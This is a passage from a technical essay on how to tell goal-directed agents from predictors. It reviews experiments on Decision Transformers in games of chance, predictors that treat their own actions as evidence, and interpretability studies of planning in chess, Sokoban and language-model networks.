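Most models did not make full use of their abilities, even with five blocks at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, though the difference was within the margin of error. Models often took too few measurements. Those that could estimate a height well as a task by itself did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 and earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current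 models, but the same method can be used to test newer ones.

A predictor could easily produce this pattern if it imitated records of people who measure carefully whenever measuring is the whole job, but in only 20% of tower-building jobs. Suppose careful builders find the best tower 90% of the time and careless builders 60%, while a random pair succeeds one time in three. The predictor would then show full skill in the separate test but score 0.58 on the tower. Conditioning on success would raise its score only to 0.61, because careful builders account for 27% of successful towers, compared with 20% of all towers. An agent that wanted the best tower and faced no penalty for measuring would always measure carefully and would score 1.

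This measure gives some agents and some predictors different scores, but the difference comes from the careless prior policy. A predictor of careful builders would also score 1, and an agent that prefers to avoid measuring could also score 0.61. Everitt and colleagues use the score to assess how far a model applies its abilities to a task, not to detect agents. For that purpose, it may not matter whether low effort comes from weak motivation or from faithful imitation of careless people. A predictor that acts can also make errors by treating its own actions as evidence, and these would be counted as lack of effort.

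### Whether the numbers measure anything objective

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any of this measures a property of the system. Some of their objections concern extreme cases. If the grid contains no cheese, every behaviour is equally optimal for a mouse looking for cheese. The maximum-entropy score is then 0, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. They make a similar point about a stone that craves cheese and a mouse that wants to enter a black hole that will swallow it anyway. MacDermott and colleagues' reading of the score as evidence handles these cases fairly well, since a mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about what it wants when nothing it does can affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that such problems can be fixed, and that Everitt and colleagues' allowance for ability may help.

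They also point out that real agents deal with other agents. When two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester who holds the second mouse's policy fixed can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and define the score as before. This no longer works if the second mouse changes its behaviour in response to the first. The objection remains a practical one in many real settings, but a score that is hard to calculate may still have a definite value.

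They think searching inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights completely determine what a network does, so the information was there and the classifiers failed to extract it. By contrast, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* concludes that testers need to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour.

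Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious objection concerns how finely one describes a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or any food, and it may want it now or later. The tester can swap the cheese for another kind, delay the meal or paint a stone yellow. Each experiment rules something out, but there is always another untested distinction. The measures all require someone to list the candidate goals or choose the variables first, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in multi-agent simulations, though they concede that the ways people use AI may change faster than the simulations.

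Defenders can accept much of this and still measure goal-directedness, and Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the scores as practical tools if the assumptions behind them are explicit. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two testers who agree on the utility function, the variables and the range of conditions should get the same score for the same system.

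However, the problem of fine description is hard to set aside when telling agents from predictors. "Reach the harbour" and "travel the way vessels that reach the harbour travel" are two such descriptions, and they predict the same behaviour wherever the usual traffic takes the route an agent would choose. A tester can distinguish them when a new canal opens or the lighthouse moves, provided that the tester has thought of both descriptions and has prevented the tracker from being retrained on the new traffic.

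## Experiments with predictors whose forecasts are acted on

A tracker that keeps forecasting the lighthouse detour after a canal has opened has out-of-date records, and newer ones would correct it. Acting predictors also make errors that more data of the same kind cannot correct. Their forecasts may describe the people in the training data perfectly and still lead to bad decisions when acted on. An acting predictor may count on luck, treat its own action as evidence, or choose as if someone less competent will make the later choices. Each error suggests a test, because a competent agent seems to have no reason to make it.

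### Counting on luck

The Decision Transformer (2021) is a goal-conditioned predictor built to act. Its developers trained it on recorded games, each labelled with its return, the total reward earned. To make it play, they entered a high return as the label and carried out the action it predicted. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to problems with several kinds of reward at once.

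Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer in games of chance. In the simplest game, one action always gives a reward of 1, a second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third also loses on average. The training data came from players who chose at random. Of those who received 1, two thirds had taken the safe action and one third had taken the second and been lucky. A perfect predictor conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

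The experiments also included two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded players always play there. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player earns 1 for making a tile of value 128. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
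|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning estimates the average value of each action, so luck doesn't skew its estimates in the same way. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four figure is doubtful because the paper's text gives its best return as 0.2. In 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve its results.

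Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER. It sorts the recorded runs into groups, and training penalises any grouping that helps predict the environment's random moves. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. Paster and colleagues also prove that a return-conditioned predictor can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

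A little randomness can do a lot of damage. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that the average return falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, and α is the share of recorded runs that reach the target. The rarer the target, the larger α's term becomes, so asking for an exceptional return is the riskiest request. In one of their examples, a good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 (taking ε = 0.01) and a bad one with probability 0.01, but the recorded players chose the good one only 1% of the time. Successes then come equally from both actions, and the predictor picks each half the time. No other target return helps, because the only other return in the data is 0.

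*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proposes another repair. It replaces the return with a learned summary of the run's future, and penalises the summary for containing information about rewards or transitions that the past and the chosen action don't already reveal. On the two-action problem above, with varying odds, it came close to the best possible score, while ordinary conditioning did not favour either action. In another test, with a walker that slips on ice, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation when 70% of the recorded moves were random, while the repaired system still performed reasonably.

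These results suggest testing a system by asking it for a particular return in a game with known odds and comparing the request with what it earns. A low score alone is not enough evidence, because it can have causes other than luck. In a navigation task without randomness in the dynamics, Brandfonbrener and colleagues surrounded the goal with a zone of negative reward. Return-conditioned systems never learned to earn a positive return there, because hardly any of the recorded random walks they were trained on had earned one.

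### Treating one's own action as evidence

When an informed person acts, an observer learns something about what that person knows. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a predictor goes wrong when it applies the same inference to its own actions. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A predictor learns from recordings that don't show what the expert was told, so it gives each box a probability of one half. After seeing the expert choose, it correctly forecasts a prize.

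Now the predictor plays. It samples a box from its own forecast, then forecasts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. This is an auto-suggestive delusion. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens afterwards, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) means that someone set the action without knowing θ. The factor P(a | θ) then drops out, because an uninformed choice carries no information about the prize. Observations made after the choice still count as evidence.

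In the box game the false certainty comes too late to affect the choice. It does real damage when the player has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing:

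| Belief that arm 3 is best | Before | After choosing it | After losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Intervening | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The conditioning player gives an arm higher odds after losing on it than before trying it, because each pull multiplies the arm's odds relative to any other arm by six and each loss divides them by only three. In one of three sample runs, this player pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds while winning five times, and in another it settled on a different wrong arm. The intervening player ended up mostly on the best arm in all three of its runs.

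Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, produced the delusion in a trained network. They used a padlock with 15 switches, flipped one at a time. The code for the first ten switches was the same in every game, and the code for the last five was random. They trained a small transformer on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, so in the recordings the lock opened once the expert had set the last five switches. The transformer could only guess those five, but after guessing it still forecast that the lock would open.

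The delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the network's forecast of success and the true probability, was 1.386. Being certain of an event with a true chance of one in four would give the same figure. The network then played games, each labelled by whether the lock had really opened, and was trained on them. The divergence fell to 0.177.

The extra training raised the network's success rate at opening the lock only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network trained only on random flips succeeded 0.05% of the time. A player who has set the first ten switches and then flips each of the last five once passes through six of the 32 possible settings, which gives a 19% chance of opening the lock. Trying all 32 takes 31 flips. The extra training corrected the network's forecast but didn't teach it to keep searching, so a test for delusion has to examine a system's forecasts as well as its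 success rate.

One way to do this is to assign the actions at random. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) defines a measure in which the tester picks a history and an action independently of the usual actor, then scores the system's forecast of what follows. The paper proves that a forecast that ignores the assigned action cannot score perfectly if different actions lead to different outcomes. In the box game, a deluded predictor would forecast a prize every time and be wrong half the time.

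### Learning from a teacher who knows more

Ortega and colleagues address this by changing the training. The learner forecasts the expert's next action, then acts itself. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the forecast is scored against that. Over many games, the learner learns that its own earlier choices are not evidence of what the expert knows. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the learner has created. Recordings alone are not enough in general, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from them an open problem. Douglas and colleagues did not use an expert, but their network needed real feedback about whether the lock had opened.

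Researchers now train language models in a way that resembles Ortega's scheme. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. As the student, the model is given a problem and writes an attempt. As the teacher, it is also given extra information, typically a verified solution, and assigns probabilities to the next word at each point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

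The extra information helps the teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) started a 1.7-billion-parameter model from failed attempts and found that the teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. The paper also proves that the best possible student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the possibilities for the hidden information. In the box game this average is one half for each box, which is the right amount of uncertainty for someone who hasn't been told.

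But averaging can remove what made the teacher successful. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to write a string of identical binary digits. The student picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 tries on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so on its own it would always succeed. The student can't know that digit while writing, so at each position the teacher's recommendations average out to a fair coin flip, and the student learns nothing.

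A deluded predictor would always succeed at this task if it had learned from complete strings written by the teacher, half of them all zeros and half all ones. After writing a 1, it would take that 1 as a sign that the hidden digit was 1 and write another. Its belief about the hidden digit would be unfounded, but it would still succeed because the digits only have to match each other. An agent would also repeat its first digit, but it would do so because the digits have to match. The delusion is therefore hard to detect from behaviour in any task where sticking to an arbitrary choice is a good plan.

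Such training has had mixed results. *DOPD* (2026) reports that when only the teacher or only the student has the extra information, performance improves slightly at first and then declines. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that teaching from hidden information is safe if the student can infer that information from what it sees, but harmful if the student would have to assume it.

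### Language models and their own words

A language model's earlier words are its own actions, but it processes them in the same way as anyone else's text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and build on it. The effect should be small when the conversation already contains the relevant facts.

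A model must be able to tell its own words from other text before it can treat them as interventions. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that many models can do this. They measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words. Five chat models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. A model trained only to predict text showed almost no difference.

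In one model, OLMo-3, the effect appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. It spread to other formats after training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The first two stages use text that the model did not write during training, so recognition does not seem to require practice with the model's own output. Another model could often identify when someone else had written the opening of its answer. It gave the correct verdict a probability between 56% and 99% on the five topics examined most closely.

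Recognition does not show that a model avoids the delusion, because a model that took its own guess as proof would also become more confident after making it, and its entropy would fall. The tests also used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and they did not cover agents that read web pages and files between actions.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how much a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning can change its choice of action. The experimenters interrupted the reasoning and added a first-person sentence stating that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up action to be correct. The model switched to that action every time when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability had been at least 0.95. *Thought Branches* (2025), however, found that models often ignored or quickly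 overrode inserted sentences they had not generated, while alternatives sampled from the model itself had more effect.

A careful agent might also trust a note recording that it has just checked. To isolate the delusion, an experimenter needs a fact available to the usual writer but not to the model, such as which box holds a prize. The model could pick a box at random in one conversation and read an informed person's identical pick in another. If it forecasts a prize with equal confidence in both, it is treating its own pick as evidence of where the prize is.

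### Expecting someone else to finish the job

Douglas and colleagues call the third error predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose a predictor learns from 800 games by people who choose at random. Of the 400 who open with a diamond, only 100 go on to play two more and win. Of the 400 who open with a heart, 200 win. Since 100 of the 300 winners opened with a diamond, the predictor, when it assumes success, opens with a diamond, the winning card, only one third of the time.

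The forecast is correct for random players but wrong for the predictor. Once the predictor has played a diamond, conditioning on success makes it play diamonds for the rest of the game, so its chance of winning from there is 1, not the random players' 1/4. Overall it wins two thirds of its games. According to Karwowski and Douglas, the predictor works out which first action leads to success if later choices follow the prior policy, when it should assume that it will make those choices itself.

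A coherent version of the same rule would give a diamond a weight of 1 and a heart a weight of 1/2. It would open with a diamond two thirds of the time and win five games in six. This is still not optimal, and Karwowski and Douglas stress that coherence and optimality are different. The losses also depend on chance in the game, because a predictor that samples its forecasts would win every time, coherent or not, if the result of every sequence were certain.

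The result also depends on how someone turns the forecasts into moves. If the predictor always plays the most likely next card, it opens with a heart and wins half its games. If it plays the most likely complete sequence, it plays three diamonds and always wins, because that sequence accounts for a third of all wins. Each of the four sequences that begin with a heart accounts for only a sixth.

A tester can make the error more visible by lengthening the game. If winning takes ten diamonds in a row, a predictor of random players opens with a diamond only 0.4% of the time, while an agent that expects to keep choosing well has no reason to change its opening. The tester can also change the population of players. With three cards and players who choose diamonds 90% of the time, the predictor opens with a diamond in 94% of games, although the rules are the same as before.

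Douglas and colleagues' experiment is less clear than their example. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to win, and scored it against an opponent who moved at random, with 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. Going first, it scored 0.71, which rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. But their measure of incoherence, the KL divergence between its play when asked to win and its play when not asked, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. They point out that their theory guarantees a fall only in the limit of many rounds. Since the opponent's moves were random, the higher score could also come from relying less on luck.

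Tests on full-scale language models were left to later work. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) comes close to the problem by training agents on successful runs to forecast their next several actions. The runs come from the agent's own policy, so the forecasts concern its own later choices. But some runs succeed by luck, and this method alone does not distinguish them from the rest.

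### When an error can be a preference

The predictor's policy in the card game looks like a mistake, but is exactly optimal for an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its chance of winning, minus the KL divergence of its play from random play. This follows from the same identity that showed the filtered walkers were optimal. The table compares four policies, using natural logarithms.

| Policy | Expected log chance of winning | KL penalty | Total | Games won |
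|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds every time | 0 | 2.08 | −2.08 | 100% |
| Heart first, then random | −0.69 | 0.69 | −1.39 | 50% |
| Coherent version | −0.23 | 0.98 | −1.21 | 83% |
| Acting predictor | −0.46 | 0.52 | −0.98 | 67% |

The predictor's total is log(3/8), where 3/8 is the random players' chance of winning, and no policy can get a higher total. An observer can therefore describe the system as an agent that has the goal of winning but is penalized for departing from random play. Lengthening the game does not distinguish the predictor from this agent, because the agent's choices change in exactly the same way. Changing the population does not distinguish them either if the agent is penalized for departing from what that population does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action example can be read the same way, as an agent with a strong habit of choosing the bad action and a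 large penalty for breaking it.

To decide between the two descriptions, the tester needs separate evidence about penalties. One option is to offer a larger prize. If this makes winning matter twice as much to the agent and the penalty stays the same, the agent should open with a diamond half the time instead of a third. A predictor that knows only whether past players won would stay at one third. This test is not decisive, because the agent might not care about the size of the prize, and a predictor might have learned that people try harder for larger prizes.

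An agent that expects to lose concentration after the first card could also open with a heart, since it would be right to avoid a plan that needs two more correct moves. If the tester lets it submit all three cards at once, it should choose three diamonds. The predictor that samples complete sequences would still do so only a third of the time.

An agent could also make the other two errors. A system that counts on luck may be an agent that likes risk. A system that becomes more confident after its own random pick behaves like a gambler who trusts his intuition, and the gambler has a goal. Agents can also be too optimistic because they model the world badly. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents in a simulated household, warns that an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may attempt actions whose preconditions do not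 hold.

A system can avoid the errors and still be a predictor. ESPER and Yang and colleagues' system both learn by predicting recorded actions, and both avoid much of the reliance on luck. Ortega's learner predicts what an expert would do and treats its own past actions correctly. A system that passes these tests may therefore be a predictor whose training separated its own choices from chance and from other people's knowledge.

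Exact numbers would be more informative than a pass or fail result. Suppose a system opened with a diamond in 33% of games after training on one population and 94% after training on another, and showed similar agreement in many other games. An observer who still called it an agent would have to attribute a new aversion to it for each population, and these aversions would explain as little as attributing a desire for a prize to the metronome.

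## Evidence from internal representations

An observer can explain away almost any behavioural error by attributing another preference to the system. Internal representations seem more promising as evidence, because an agent must represent its goal in some way and estimate which states are closer to it, though a good predictor of successful runs needs much of the same information.

### What a predictor has to contain

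One can also reverse the h-transform and recover h by comparing the conditioned forecasts with the reference ones. Suppose a predictor can forecast both ordinary walkers in the corridor and walkers who will end at the door. It gives a first step to the right a probability of 1/2 for ordinary walkers and 3/4 for those who will end at the door, so that step must multiply the chance of success by 3/2. If the walker goes right, right, left, right, the four ratios are 3/2, 4/3, 1 and 2, and their product is 4. The chance of success at the door is 1, so it must have been 1/4 at the start. With both sets of forecasts, one can calculate the value of every state from which the walker can still reach the door.

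Accurate forecasts of both kinds therefore amount to a value function, although the network need not store the values in a readable form. A predictor that has learned only from the edited film does not need a value function. It could work from a table of biases, as the clerk does, because the film is the same for a 3/4 coin as for a fair one, even though the chance of success at the start is 42% with the 3/4 coin and 25% with the fair one.

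*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) found that, in systems that learn to reach many different goals, the goal representations learned for estimating values were not the best ones for predicting actions, even when the value estimates were reliable. This can happen in the corridor if one door is two steps to the right and another is two steps to the left. A walker at the start has the same chance of reaching either door, but the likely first steps are in opposite directions.

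With these limits, good predictors of success should contain value-like quantities. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two small sets of neurons in language models that carry such quantities. The activity of "value neurons" predicts the expected value of the model's current state as it works through a problem, and "dopamine neurons" track how much each reasoning step changes that expectation. A system that only forecast how successful solutions continue would need both quantities too, because its forecasts depend on how much each possible step raises or lowers the chance of success. These neurons therefore don't show that the model is motivated, despite their names.

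### What more an experimenter could look for

Another weakness of probes is that they can read information the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. They argue that claims about planning need causal evidence, which means changing a representation and seeing what happens to the output. Two common methods are activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another, and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations.

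Researchers can use these tools to test whether changing the represented goal redirects behaviour, whether a single representation of the goal serves many tasks, and whether the network compares possible actions by their consequences. A goal-conditioned predictor could pass all three tests, though a bundle of fixed habits would fail them. The harbour tracker, for example, uses one destination setting for every harbour, and changing that setting changes the heading. The tracker also gives more weight to headings that are more likely to lead to arrival.

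The two systems still weigh actions differently. A predictor multiplies each action's chance of success by how common the action is among the people it predicts, then normalizes. Suppose a new canal makes arrival certain, the old route succeeds half the time, and 5% of crews use the canal. The predictor then gives the canal a probability of about 10%, while an agent that only wants to arrive takes it every time. The most informative evidence inside a network would therefore show whether it weighs how common an action is as well as the action's consequences. However, an agent with a KL penalty for departing from common behavior would still look like the predictor.

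### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B. This is a small open-weight model from OpenAI, well behind the frontier. It received a text drawing of a square grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, then wrote out some reasoning and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from fully open to mazes with a single route between any two points.

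The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not change its performance by a statistically significant amount. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key.

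Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the lighthouse detour, a trip to the key fits both an agent and a predictor. If most players who finish a level have picked up a key on the way, a predictor of successful players will forecast that trip. An agent that mistakenly believed it might need the key would also go there. The null result for rotated and reflected grids doesn't favour either description, because a predictor trained on varied data should handle those grids too.

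The internal half of the study used probes trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Given those activations and a square's coordinates, one probe predicted what was in the square. It was right for about 70% of squares. It usually found the model's position and the goal but also wrongly marked squares next to them. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average. Another probe estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps. In these grids the value of a square depends only on that distance, so this is also a rough probe for value.

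They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They interpret this as a sign that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The table breaks the figures down by wall density.

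| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column would be more informative with a baseline. Where each map has a single best direction, a wrong move picked at random from the other three would be correct on the decoded map at most a third of the time, and the figure for mazes is only just above that. In open grids, which have the highest figures, two directions are often equally good, so a random wrong move is more likely to be correct. Averaged over grid sizes, the real grid predicts 86.9% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map does, so the probe has probably lost some detail that the model uses.

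A predictor with an inaccurate internal map would make the same kind of mistake as an agent with one. If its map misplaced the goal by two squares, it would predict the moves of someone heading for the wrong square. Agreement between the model's moves and its map is evidence that the model uses something like the map, but it could be using it either to predict moves or to choose them.

The evidence for plans is weaker. A decoder had to produce the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't extrapolate from its own earlier answers. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before it. The model has usually settled on a move by the end of the reasoning, so it is unsurprising that a decoder can read it. The decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases at best, which is far above the 0.1%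 expected from guessing but is little evidence of a multi-move plan. The decoder was also trained to match whatever the model went on to do, so it could succeed by reading either an intention or the model's forecast of its own moves.

Patching did not show whether these representations drive behaviour. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of small grids with different best moves by changing the position of the goal or the model. Copying activations from one grid to the other at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at every layer always did. But replacing the activations at every layer for the part of the prompt that holds the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, so this result confirms little more than that the model's move depends on the grid.

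Okcu, Wang and colleagues, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried again with the same model and a grid with a key and a door. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action to the activations near the end of the reasoning produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations over the last dozen words or so of reasoning produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases at best, even though activations from the same place could be used to predict how decided the model was. The written reasoning affected the model's choice much more. When given the opening of its reasoning from a different decision, the model put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that belonged to that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally chosen for the current position.

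A predictor of text would also follow the borrowed reasoning, since people usually act on the reasoning they have just written down. An agent that checked its moves against the grid should have resisted it more. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Its preferred move changed 682 times during the sampled reasoning, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its reports about the current position changing between right and wrong. This is not strong evidence against choice by consequences, because an agent can change its mind by thinking further about facts it already had.

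### Look-ahead in a chess network

Clearer causal evidence comes from a chess network whose task was prediction. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible continuations of the game. They switched off the search and examined the part of the network that suggests moves from a single position. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, in order to focus on positions where looking ahead matters.

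Their patching experiments altered one square at a time. In puzzles where the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again, the square where that second move will land was unusually important. Corrupting it in a middle layer reduced the probability of the correct first move, with an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

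The network that gave these results is close to being a pure predictor. According to Jenner and colleagues, its developers trained this version on records of an earlier version's searches, to predict how much of each search would go to each possible move. Learning to predict a planner well was enough to produce internal look-ahead, so look-ahead alone does not show that a network learned to pursue a goal of its own.

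Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often looks ahead correctly but then plays a different move. They checked which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but ended up playing another. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, but the final layers shifted the choice towards safe, quiet moves and away from sacrifices. Steering the network against this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

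The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the puzzles it failed, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. An agent that compared moves by its own estimates of their consequences would have solved nearly all of these puzzles. A faithful predictor of the search would also have solved them, because the search puts almost all its weight on the winning move in these positions, so the network falls short as a predictor of the search too. It seems instead to have favored typical moves over moves with better consequences, as one would expect from a predictor of typical play.

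### Plans in a network trained on reward

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, with no records of other players to imitate and no built-in model of the rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable.

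They trained probes to predict, for every square, which way a box would next leave it and from which side the player would next enter it. When drawn as arrows, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. Forcing the player to stand still for the first five moves gave the network time to improve its routes. This extra time began to help the network solve more levels at the same stage of training that the routes became readable.

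The researchers then edited the routes. In levels with a short route and a long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the first step of the long route. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns. When the choice concerned a box's route, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. These interventions are much more successful than those on GPT-OSS-20B, and they leave little doubt that the network acts on the routes.

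Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Separate channels represent the squares where a box or the player will move in each direction, and learned connections extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative grow. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 route channels at each step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on boards ten squares wide to solve a board forty squares wide.

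Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing a network that compares possible actions by their consequences. Even so, a predictor of expert Sokoban players could contain the same mechanism. To forecast an expert's next push, it would have to find the route the expert is likely to take, and the chess network shows that training on forecasts can produce this kind of computation. If someone edited the predictor's representation so that a box took a longer route, it would forecast the first push along that route.

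The best reason to call the Sokoban network an agent is that it was not trained to predict another player's moves, and training kept whatever computation led to solved levels. This is evidence about where its plans came from, but either an agent or a predictor could have the same plans. The experiments above edited the planned routes. A more direct test of the network's goal would be to move a target in its representation while leaving the target in place on the board, and see whether new routes form towards the false target.

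### Words chosen in advance

Language models sometimes select a word well before they write it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a different line ending with "habit".

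The experiment shows that the chosen rhyme shapes the words leading up to it, but this would also happen in a good predictor of verse. Poets often choose the rhyme first and write towards it, so a reader who has guessed the last word can better predict the middle of the line. The calculation is the same as for the walkers, with the rhyme in place of the door.

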